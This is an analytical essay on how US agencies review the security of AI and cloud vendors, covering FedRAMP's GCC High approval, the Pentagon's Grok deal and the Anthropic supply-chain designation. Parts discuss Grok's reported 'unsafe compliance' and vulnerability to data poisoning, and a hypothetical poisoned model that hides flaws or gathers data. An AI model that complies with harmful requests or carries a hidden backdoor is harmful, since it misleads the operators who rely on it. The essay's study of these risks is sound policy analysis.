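After the approval, the Trump administration cut FedRAMP to about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million. The cuts could not have caused the approval, but they matter because someone has to enforce the conditions FedRAMP attached to it. The GSA says the programme now has stronger oversight and accountability.

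### Assessors paid by Microsoft

The firms that assessed GCC High had a separate conflict of interest because Microsoft chose and paid them, much as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their pollution auditors. A firm that annoyed Microsoft could lose a valuable client, whether or not any agency used the product.

FedRAMP knew about this problem and encouraged assessors to tell it privately about concerns they were unwilling to raise with their clients or put in official reports. A former reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 two firms, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted to FedRAMP that it was difficult or impossible to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. According to the reviewer, both firms recommended the product anyway.

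Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions. Kratos, which replaced Coalfire as the assessor, stands by its recommendation and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. It also disputes that its discussions with FedRAMP were a back channel. FedRAMP thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder and put the firm on a corrective plan that could have led to it losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training.

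The General Services Administration says that the payment system creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards, and that assessors should report problems formally so that the vendor can fix them. Formal reporting would be better, because neither the vendor nor an agency that reads only the official report will know what an assessor said in private.

Paying the assessors from a central fund, as the Gujarat experiment did, would address this conflict. It might have brought Microsoft's missing information into the official record sooner. But the Justice Department would still have had a deployed product to defend, and Pentagon contractors would still have needed the approval. Conversely, an agency with no stake in GCC High could still have received a report from assessors who feared losing Microsoft's business.

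### Officials who later worked for Microsoft

Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. That year it also hired Lisa Monaco, deputy attorney general until January, as its president of global affairs. Bergin had been an Army official before joining Microsoft and representing it in the FedRAMP dispute.

Rogers's move to Microsoft fits Tirole's idea that companies can reward officials with later jobs, but doesn't show that Microsoft did this. The department approved GCC High about five years before Microsoft hired Rogers, and the department's dependence on the product is enough to explain Rogers's later support. Microsoft says there was "absolutely no connection" between the hiring and the decisions about GCC High, and that it followed all relevant rules.

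ProPublica does not report that Monaco was involved in the approval. In 2021, she announced that the Justice Department would pursue contractors that failed to follow federal cybersecurity standards. Microsoft says she does not work on federal contracts or have any role in its dealings with the federal government.

The department had another possible conflict of interest, because it would be responsible for bringing a fraud case if a company it bought from had misled the government about security. It has brought such cases, most recently charging a former Accenture employee, who has pleaded not guilty. There is no public sign of a case over GCC High, which may mean the department had no grounds for one.

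### How far the case applies to AI models

An agency can probably replace an AI model more easily than an office suite. GCC High holds an organisation's email, and nearly everyone there uses it in their work. If an agency reaches several models through one portal, its staff can put the same question to Gemini instead of ChatGPT the next day. Replacing a model becomes harder once the agency has built agents, tested them with that model and written procedures around the results. The Pentagon's effort to replace Claude on its classified networks is a harder test of how replaceable a model is than switching chatbots.

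Being able to replace a vendor easily helps an agency only if another vendor is secure enough. FedRAMP's reviewers believed that Amazon and Google could supply diagrams that Microsoft could not, so they could cite those companies as a better standard. An agency concerned about how well AI developers protect their model weights may have no clearly better developer to switch to.

Agencies can also start using AI products before their security review is complete, as they did with GCC High. The government is trying to shorten the wait through FedRAMP 20x, a reform that uses more automation and aims to cut approval times by up to half. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam* (Will, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Perplexity, an AI company, received the first full certification under the new process at roughly the old "moderate" level. A faster decision gives agencies less time to become dependent on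 a product, which would have helped with GCC High. It could also give reviewers less time to discover that a vendor can't explain its own system, unless the automated checks are good at finding such gaps.

The government has less leverage over the security of model weights than it had over GCC High, because agencies have started using the models without any required review of that security. Microsoft needed FedRAMP's approval, which reviewers could withhold. If the government now began inspecting developers' training clusters, its assessors would start roughly where the second GCC High team did in 2024, with the product already in use across the government. They would also have to ask the developer for most of their evidence, and the longer the developer took to answer, the harder it would be to refuse.

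A warning like the one FedRAMP attached to GCC High would be less useful for model weights. Agencies could read that warning and decide whether to trust Microsoft with their own data. But many of the people whom a theft of weights could harm would have no say in an agency's decision to accept the risk.

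## Pressure to deploy quickly: the approval of Grok for classified use

In February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to let xAI's model, Grok, run on classified networks, although reviewers at the NSA, the GSA and the Pentagon itself had reportedly raised concerns about it. The Pentagon had an interest in deploying Grok, and a new strategy had just strengthened that interest. But it did not already depend on Grok for classified work, because Claude was then the only model on its classified networks. By contrast, agencies were already using GCC High when FedRAMP approved it and would have struggled to replace it.

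The reported concerns were about how Grok behaves and how easily someone could manipulate it. As far as is known, none were about how well xAI protects Grok's weights.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He told the CDAO to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future model purchases.

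The CDAO must also measure how quickly its main AI projects put products into use and report the results every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. It must rank a longer list of projects by speed and impact, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use each system and how much it helps their work.

Hegseth listed authorizations to operate, along with testing and certification, among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. Michael's office runs a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Michael, who receives the monthly speed figures, is also in charge of the board that can waive checks that slow deployment. The memorandum doesn't require the board to publish its waivers.

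Three days later Hegseth gave a speech at the headquarters of SpaceX, the rocket company run by xAI's founder, Elon Musk. According to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department would now treat barriers to testing and authorization as "operational risks". He also promised that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, later that month. Anyone at the Pentagon who assessed Grok after that knew the head of the department had publicly committed to it.

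### How speed targets affect assessors

Officials who approve systems have traditionally risked more blame for approving an insecure product than for taking an extra three months to review it, which can make assessors too cautious. The strategy makes delays visible by giving senior officials a monthly figure for them, but it doesn't require a matching figure for the flaws that assessors find or get fixed.

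The 30-day target also limits what an assessor can do. One person working full time has about 170 hours in 30 days, whereas FedRAMP's reviewers spent 480 hours on GCC High and still could not see how it protected data. A new model often needs less work, because the cloud service that will run it may already have an authorization. The 30 days begin at public release, so an agency could start testing earlier if the developer gave it access. But an assessor who expects a short deadline may leave out any test that takes longer.

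The board's power to waive requirements could affect findings in two ways. If the board approves a product despite a known flaw, the assessors have less reason to play down the flaw, because their report no longer blocks approval. If the board waives the test itself, there is no finding to report. The memorandum allows both, as long as no statute requires the test.

There were probably few weight-security rules to waive. No rule required officials to inspect a developer's training cluster, so an official who suggested it would have been proposing a new barrier just as Hegseth was ordering staff to remove existing ones. Congress had already ordered the Pentagon, in the 2026 defence act, to write security requirements for the AI it buys. The board can't waive that order, but it is less clear whether it could waive the resulting requirements.

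The strategy may also influence developers. A company that held back a model from government customers while it improved its security would do worse on the 30-day criterion than one that didn't wait. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* predicts shorter timelines for testing and authorization, but also continued strict cybersecurity requirements for contractors.

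### The military cost of delay

The Pentagon argues that slow approval is itself dangerous. Hegseth expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend. If models improve every few months, a force that takes a year to approve one will always fight with an outdated tool. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Michael as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

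The Biden administration's 2023 strategy also called for the rapid adoption of commercial models, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), which is critical of the current administration's strategy. The article adds that Russia and China are adopting AI faster too.

Quick approval can also reduce dependence on a single vendor. While Claude was the only model on classified networks, each month spent assessing a second model prolonged the government's reliance on Anthropic alone.

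These are good reasons to accept more risk, but weaker reasons to find out less about it. An official can't weigh the harm from delay against a risk that nobody has measured. Hegseth's sentence also covers every model in advance, but whether a risk is worth accepting ought to depend on the flaw and on the work the model will do. A tendency to obey harmful requests matters much less in a tool that fills in travel forms than in one that helps choose targets.

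If AI is a race, the Pentagon also has a strong reason to care about weight security, because a thief could wipe out the American lead, which Amodei put at rarely more than six to twelve months. Suppose that inspecting a developer would shorten that lead by one month and a theft would eliminate it. The inspection would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of theft by more than about 8 percentage points with a twelve-month lead, or 17 points with a six-month lead. This crude calculation probably overstates the delay, because the inspectors could work at the developer's data centre while other staff tested and deployed the model, and there might then be no delay.

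### What reviewers reportedly thought of Grok

Most of what the public knows about the reviews comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relies heavily on unnamed sources. The table shows which events are on the record.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The NSA reviews several models and has particular concerns about Grok | Anonymous sources |
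| Before 20 January 2025 | The CDAO declines to pursue any use of Grok | Anonymous sources |
| July 2025 | The CDAO makes xAI an award worth up to $200 million | Official announcement |
| September 2025 | The GSA agrees a government-wide deal for Grok | Official announcement |
| By February 2026 | A GSA team circulates a critical report on Grok | Anonymous sources, with a quotation from the report |
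| Mid-February 2026 | The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI leaves | Departure on the record, reasons from anonymous sources |
| 23 February 2026 | News of the agreement on classified use | Unnamed defence official |
| 15 March 2026 | Senator Warren writes to Hegseth | Published letter |
| 31 August 2026 | Grok joins GenAI.mil | Official announcement |

The NSA's review is classified. People familiar with it told the newspaper that Grok raised security concerns that other models, including Claude, did not, and that these concerns discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using it. They did not describe the concerns. xAI was not yet established at the Pentagon at the time, so the NSA had no existing purchase to defend.

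The CDAO refused, reportedly because its staff found it hard to trace the data xAI had used to train Grok, thought its safeguards were weak and said it did not follow federal standards for responsible AI. They also reportedly thought xAI had done too little red teaming (attacking its own product to find flaws). The same office gave xAI its award a few months later, under a new administration.

A GSA team studying AI reported that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without extra safeguards Grok was too willing to do what users asked. The GSA was also selling Grok to other agencies. When GSA (2025) announced that deal, Josh Gruenbaum, head of its Federal Acquisition Service, thanked xAI for helping to speed up adoption. The team's report is therefore evidence that staff at an agency that both buys and assesses AI can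 still criticise a product the agency has bought.

The GSA's response to the report is less clear. It kept Grok off USAi, a site where federal employees try out different models. The newspaper's sources attributed this largely to safety concerns. But officials were also told to put xAI's logo on the site. Gruenbaum said on the record that the GSA had followed its established procedures and was determined to keep the work "on schedule".

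A team led by Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems. Johnson then left. People familiar with the matter said this was partly because safety had become an afterthought in the rush to expand AI. Johnson's public post did not give that reason, but it praised the team for coping with "impossible situations", which could refer to many things.

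People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said that recent tests showed it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which an attacker uses false or manipulated data to corrupt the data a model relies on. An attacker may be able to do this without breaking into where the developer keeps the weights, so a model can be easy to poison even if its weights are very hard to steal.

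If these accounts are right, the reviewers did not soften their findings, and any bias affected the decision to go ahead. The same was true of GCC High, but FedRAMP attached its doubts to the approval so agencies could read them. The Pentagon is not known to have published its agreement with xAI or any assessment behind it.

Senator Warren (2026) sent Hegseth ten questions and asked for answers by 30 March. She wanted a copy of the agreement, a summary of the NSA's and GSA's concerns and an account of what the Pentagon had done about each one. Her last question was whether Grok had gone through any testing and evaluation. No answer has become public, but the Pentagon may have replied in private, so the lack of a public answer doesn't show that it skipped the tests.

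An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation goes further than Warren did. It argues that using Grok across federal agencies conflicts with the government's standards for AI, and that the government must suspend that use until a full safety review is complete.

### Other reasons for choosing Grok

The Pentagon may have wanted a replacement for Claude. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* reported that the Pentagon was threatening to cut ties with Anthropic in a dispute over limits on Claude's use, and was hurrying its talks with Google and OpenAI for the same reason. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment' when defense leaders realized how* (Ma, 2026) reported that Michael later described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic was. On this account, the Pentagon urgently wanted to deploy another vendor's model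 because it depended on Anthropic's. That would explain the timing of the agreement well. It would not explain as well why Hegseth had already announced in January, as Defense One reported, that Grok was coming to classified networks, unless the Pentagon already expected to lose Claude.

xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's demand that the military be free to use its model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had refused, and Axios reported that it was unclear whether OpenAI would agree. The January strategy orders officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, so a vendor that had already accepted it had a real advantage. This is probably the best explanation of why xAI reached an agreement before Google and OpenAI did. The wording sets what the customer may do with a model and has no bearing on how secure the model is.

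Political ties are harder to assess. Musk had been a senior White House adviser to President Trump. DefenseScoop reported that Warren asked in a September 2025 letter whether Musk had used undue influence to win the July award. Her March letter cites an NBC News report in which a former defence employee called xAI a late addition to the group of four companies. *Elon Musk's xAI Tools Under Fire From US Government Over Safety* (Haider, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal found the debate over which models to use had become increasingly political.

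IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* reports that, according to ethics filings, Michael sold xAI shares worth between $5 million and $25 million on 9 January 2026, the date of the strategy memorandum and about six weeks before news of the classified agreement. He still owned them in December, when the Pentagon announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil. It is not publicly known whether he took part in decisions about xAI while he held the shares. His personal financial interest is separate from the department's own wish to deploy Grok.

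The Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the same size of award and later signed classified agreements with seven companies besides SpaceX, so political favour can't fully explain Grok's approval. It might explain why reviewers' objections to Grok had so little effect, but no public document shows that it did.

Grok may have improved. The NSA reviewed it 15 months before the agreement, a long time for an AI model, and xAI could have fixed the problems since then. Improvement would be a good reason to set aside the NSA's review but not the later warnings, because the poisoning tests were recent and the GSA's report appears to have been too. Officials also thought Grok was good at imitating an enemy, which is useful in war games. But Gregory Allen, who once worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told The Wall Street Journal that Grok and Claude were not equals in all the capabilities the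 military needs.

Several of these explanations are probably true. The Pentagon wanted another model quickly, xAI offered the terms it wanted, and senior officials had already publicly committed to Grok. The case is reasonable evidence that an agency that does not depend on a product may still approve it over reviewers' objections. The evidence that the new speed rules caused the approval is much weaker. No waiver for Grok from the Barrier Removal Board is publicly known, and the officials who signed the approval might have accepted the same risks under the old rules.

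### From wanting Grok to needing it

Within four months, the Pentagon was describing Grok as nearly indispensable. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued xAI over the gas turbines that power its data centres near the Tennessee-Mississippi border, alleging that xAI ran them without permits required by the Clean Air Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case.

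The motion quotes a declaration by Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO. Stanley called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security" and said Grok was one of only three models suitable for critical missions on secret and top secret networks. Stanley also credited Grok, used through the Maven system, with helping American forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the attack on Iran.

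The government had a reason to exaggerate because it wanted to win the case. It also had two other suitable models, by its own count. Even so, a model used in combat operations is much harder to give up than one still under review. An assessor who found a serious flaw in Grok in June would have faced the same problem FedRAMP faced with GCC High, although the Pentagon had been using Grok on classified networks for only a few months.

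The filing also shows a buyer using its need for a product as a reason not to enforce a law against the vendor. The law concerned air pollution, which mainly harms xAI's neighbours. The Pentagon would have more reason to enforce security rules, at least where the danger was to its own systems.

Grok took longer to reach the Pentagon's unclassified portal, GenAI.mil. Hegseth had promised it for January, but it didn't arrive until 31 August. An unnamed official told Vincent that day that the department was "moving at wartime speed". The reason for the seven-month delay isn't public. It may have been the security clearance for sensitive unclassified data, which would mean that ordinary checks could still hold up a product the secretary wanted. Contract talks or technical work could equally have caused it.

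### What is known about xAI's weight security

In the same declaration, quoted by ESG Dive, Stanley said that xAI trains and upgrades its Grok models, including the Pentagon's, on a supercomputer called Colossus 2. Grok's weights must therefore be on that cluster at least while xAI trains them. The Pentagon has told a court that the cluster's electricity supply matters to national security, but there is no public sign that anyone in government has examined how well xAI protects the weights there. The contents of the NSA's review are secret, so it might have covered this, but the agency was comparing language models, which suggests that it tested the models without inspecting the companies.

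The only direct evidence comes from xAI. In the policy in force when it signed the classified agreement, xAI (2025) claims its security is enough to prevent theft by "a motivated non-state actor". It mentions encrypting the weights, limiting access by role and watching for unauthorised transfers. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, an online critique of an earlier version, quotes the same claim and says the document as a whole suggests that xAI isn't thinking seriously about catastrophic risks.

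xAI did not claim in the policy that it could stop a foreign intelligence service, the kind of thief the Pentagon has most reason to fear. This would not have set xAI far apart from competitors such as Anthropic, whose published standard at the time was also aimed mainly at non-state attackers.

xAI (2026) replaced the policy in June 2026. It now promises to maintain a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it defends against, including state-sponsored ones, and to review it at least once a year. In the new version, xAI no longer claims that its current security is sufficient to stop any particular kind of attacker. xAI says it based its security standards on NIST SP 800-171, the federal standard for defence contractors. It says it also has SOC 2 evaluations, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Those standards should make theft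 harder if xAI applies them to its training cluster, but meeting them doesn't show that the cluster could withstand an attack by a state.

Two senators who were worried about Grok asked about its security, but neither asked how well xAI protects the model's weights. In February 2026 Senator Van Hollen (2026) asked Hegseth whether X or any third party, including SpaceX, would be able to see what Pentagon staff typed into Grok and its answers. Senator Warren's ten questions covered leaks of military information, data poisoning and mistakes in choosing targets.

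## Security judgments in a contract dispute: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials approved GCC High and Grok despite reviewers' doubts. In March 2026, by contrast, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, formally determining that the company endangered national security systems. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The designation came days after the company refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose.

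A buyer can gain from a harsh security judgment as well as from a lenient one. If a bad finding would lose a vendor a lot of business, the buyer can use the threat of one to bargain. Even without a threat, a dispute may lead officials to think worse of the vendor.

The Pentagon's stated fear was that Anthropic itself might alter or withhold Claude. The Pentagon did not cite poor protection of Claude's weights against theft among its reasons.

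### Two limits on the use of Claude

The best account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on facts that neither side contested. Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision, but they allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon typed into Claude.

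The Pentagon had accepted these terms while checking the company fairly thoroughly. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting a top secret facility clearance. In June 2025 Claude also received authorization at FedRAMP's High level and at Impact Levels 4 and 5. The clearance is relevant because it covers owners and managers, the people to examine if the concern is that a supplier might commit sabotage.

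In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every limit on its use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept the two. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore largely about who should decide how Claude could be used.

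Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael by email for three months. He argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said nothing about its models being insecure. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's wording. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national defence.

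Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon could keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement.

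### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more often applies the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments.

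Under the Pentagon's regulations for the older law, the under secretary for intelligence should provide the risk assessment. Michael provided it instead, while he was still negotiating the contract. He said that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for such assessments when they concern AI. Even if that is correct, he was both negotiating with the vendor and judging how dangerous it was. That conflict is more direct than in the GCC High and Grok cases, where the reviewers who raised doubts were not arranging the deal.

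Michael's assessment is a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth's announcement. Michael wrote that the risk had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable threat. He gave four reasons:

- Anthropic insisted on limits that went beyond the law.
- It wanted an "approval role" in military operations.
- It used the talks for publicity and became hostile in the press.
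- Its leaders questioned a use of Claude in an active operation.

The first reason describes the dispute accurately, but there is little evidence for two of the others. Michael later traced the "approval role" to a meeting in December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them to ask for an exception to a limit. Having to call a company during an emergency would be a drawback, but Anthropic was offering a way to get around its own rule.

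The questioned operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to press reports that Anthropic gave the court (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). An Anthropic executive had raised the operation with a contractor, and Michael feared that the company might disable its software. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

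Michael also worried that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model could deteriorate as Anthropic added new data, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" with hidden biases or back doors.

### Whether weight security played any part

Weights do appear in the Pentagon's reasoning. Bot Mutiny reports that Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He feared tampering by the developer itself. Anthropic makes the weights and could change them even if its defences could stop every foreign intelligence service. Michael's concern therefore did not arise from poor weight security, and improving that security would not have resolved it.

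The 2018 law might still apply to weight security in another case. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes the law as covering the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. That description would easily fit a hacker who altered weights in a developer's training cluster. It probably would not fit a thief who only copied them, because the Pentagon's copy would still work as before, so a designation is a poor tool for dealing with the theft of weights.

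### The California case

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws provide different routes for review. In California, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the measures before her. The administration then removed the label there and allowed officials and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. On 27 August the judge ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

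Much of the argument was about what a developer can do to a model after delivery. Anthropic's executives stated under oath that a deployed Claude model does not change and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic trains a new model that replaces the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this.

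The Pentagon's position changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that a future version might already be poisoned when delivered. They accepted that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left trustworthiness as the only difference between Anthropic and its competitors.

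Judge Lin agreed that courts should defer to the government on national security, but found a "lack of any articulable basis" for suspecting covert sabotage. The older law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and in her view a company that argues openly about a contract is not an adversary. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had not shown that it considered milder measures. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

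### The D.C. Circuit case

Only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can review a designation under the 2018 law. On 8 April its judges refused to suspend this second designation while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war. For the next few months, the first designation was suspended and the second was in force.

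At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas was concerned that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

The court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September. Katsas, joined by Rao, noted that the 2018 law covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The two judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also read the law's terms broadly, so that to manipulate a product can mean to control it with skill, and to deny a function can mean to decline to allow it.

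Anthropic had said it has no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Lin had answered the same point by noting that the Pentagon tests new versions and decides when to install them. The disagreement depends partly on whether tests can reveal a deliberately hidden change. If they can't, the Pentagon has the same problem with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

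The majority called for "more deference" on national security and applied it to the question of alternatives. They held that Hegseth did not have to examine every way each contractor might use Claude, because he could choose "a clean break" over delay and expense. They also found that the lack of advance notice did no harm, since Anthropic had responded afterwards and Hegseth had turned the company down on 3 June.

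Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deception and subversion and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
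| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the conduct be hostile? | Yes, in Judge Lin's view | No, by two votes to one |
| Was the designation about Anthropic's speech? | Largely | No, about its refusal of a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation set aside, 27 August | Designation upheld, 25 September |

The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the older law, but the two rulings conflict over free speech and over how much explanation the Pentagon had to give. Neither court found evidence of a plan to sabotage Claude. Even the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the exclusion, treated the designation as the result of a failed negotiation in which Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential.

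On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and in mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements point to a narrower law (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

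### The NSA's use of Mythos

On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, Anthropic announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work. It limited access to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. The NSA, although part of the Pentagon, was one of them, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Scoop*. One of the sources said other parts of the department were using Mythos too.

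It isn't known how the NSA used the model. Most other organisations with access used it to look for security flaws in their own systems. If a vendor withdrew its model, that work would suffer less than a military operation would, because the agency could go back to older methods of finding flaws. Someone who sincerely doubted Anthropic's reliability might therefore accept Mythos for finding flaws but reject Claude for military operations.

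The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. A poisoned model could omit the most serious flaws from its reports or collect extensive information about the systems it examined. Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

The NSA has the expertise to judge Anthropic's security, and it may have done so before using Mythos. But it also had a strong reason to use the model, since few other organisations had one of this kind. Its decision shows that it accepted whatever risks it saw, but provides little evidence of how well Anthropic protects the weights. When Amodei met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent that month, they discussed Anthropic's "security practices" as well as the government's use of Mythos. Neither side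 has published what it said about those practices or that use.

Unauthorised users also reportedly gained access to Mythos through a contractor. This is closer to an ordinary security failure than anything in Michael's memorandum. It is relevant to how carefully Anthropic and its partners control who can use a model, and an assessor would want to know whether the same partners could reach the weights. But being able to send prompts to a model doesn't give someone a copy of it. The incident can't have influenced the designation, because Anthropic gave outsiders access to Mythos only after the designation was made.

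### How long it took to leave Claude

The time the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude roughly indicates how much it depended on Anthropic. Civilian agencies acted quickly after the president's order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave military offices up to 180 days to remove them.

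That period ended at the beginning of September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had missed its first deadline by at least a week, although the California injunction may have slowed the work. Michael's end-of-month date was a forecast, so it doesn't establish that the remaining work moved before October.

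Work on the Maven system, where American forces had relied on Claude in combat, had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He had led the dispute with Anthropic, so he had a motive to say so. One official with access to the Pentagon's portal told Vincent that tasks that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed this mainly on features missing from the portal, such as the ability to build agents, so the difference in time isn't a fair comparison of the models.

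Six months or more is a substantial delay, but it suggests weaker dependence than with GCC High, which officials thought would be very difficult to remove at all. The Pentagon also kept using Claude during the move, so it never had to do without a model. But it had an order from the president and the close attention of senior officials. An assessor who found that a vendor's weights were easy to steal could not count on similar support for months of disruptive work.

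The next move should be easier, because the Pentagon now has several vendors on its classified networks. Having more vendors makes it easier for an agency to act on a bad finding, but it also makes the agency's threats more credible. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors. An agency that depends on a vendor tends to be lenient, and as that dependence weakens, an agency that wants something from the vendor can be harsh with less risk to itself.

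### Sincere judgment or means of pressure

The argument that the Pentagon's security judgment was sincere starts from an army's need to know that its tools will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model, but it could refuse to supply the next model or train that model to decline certain tasks. The Pentagon would struggle to remedy either problem quickly, and it cannot tell from a model's weights how the model will behave.

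Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is less contradictory than it first appears. Judge Lin reasoned that a company can't be both essential to national security and a danger to it, but a supplier is most dangerous when the buyer can't do without it and doubts that it will deliver. The threat is still hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because forcing a resentful company to build military models would give it a motive to tamper with them.

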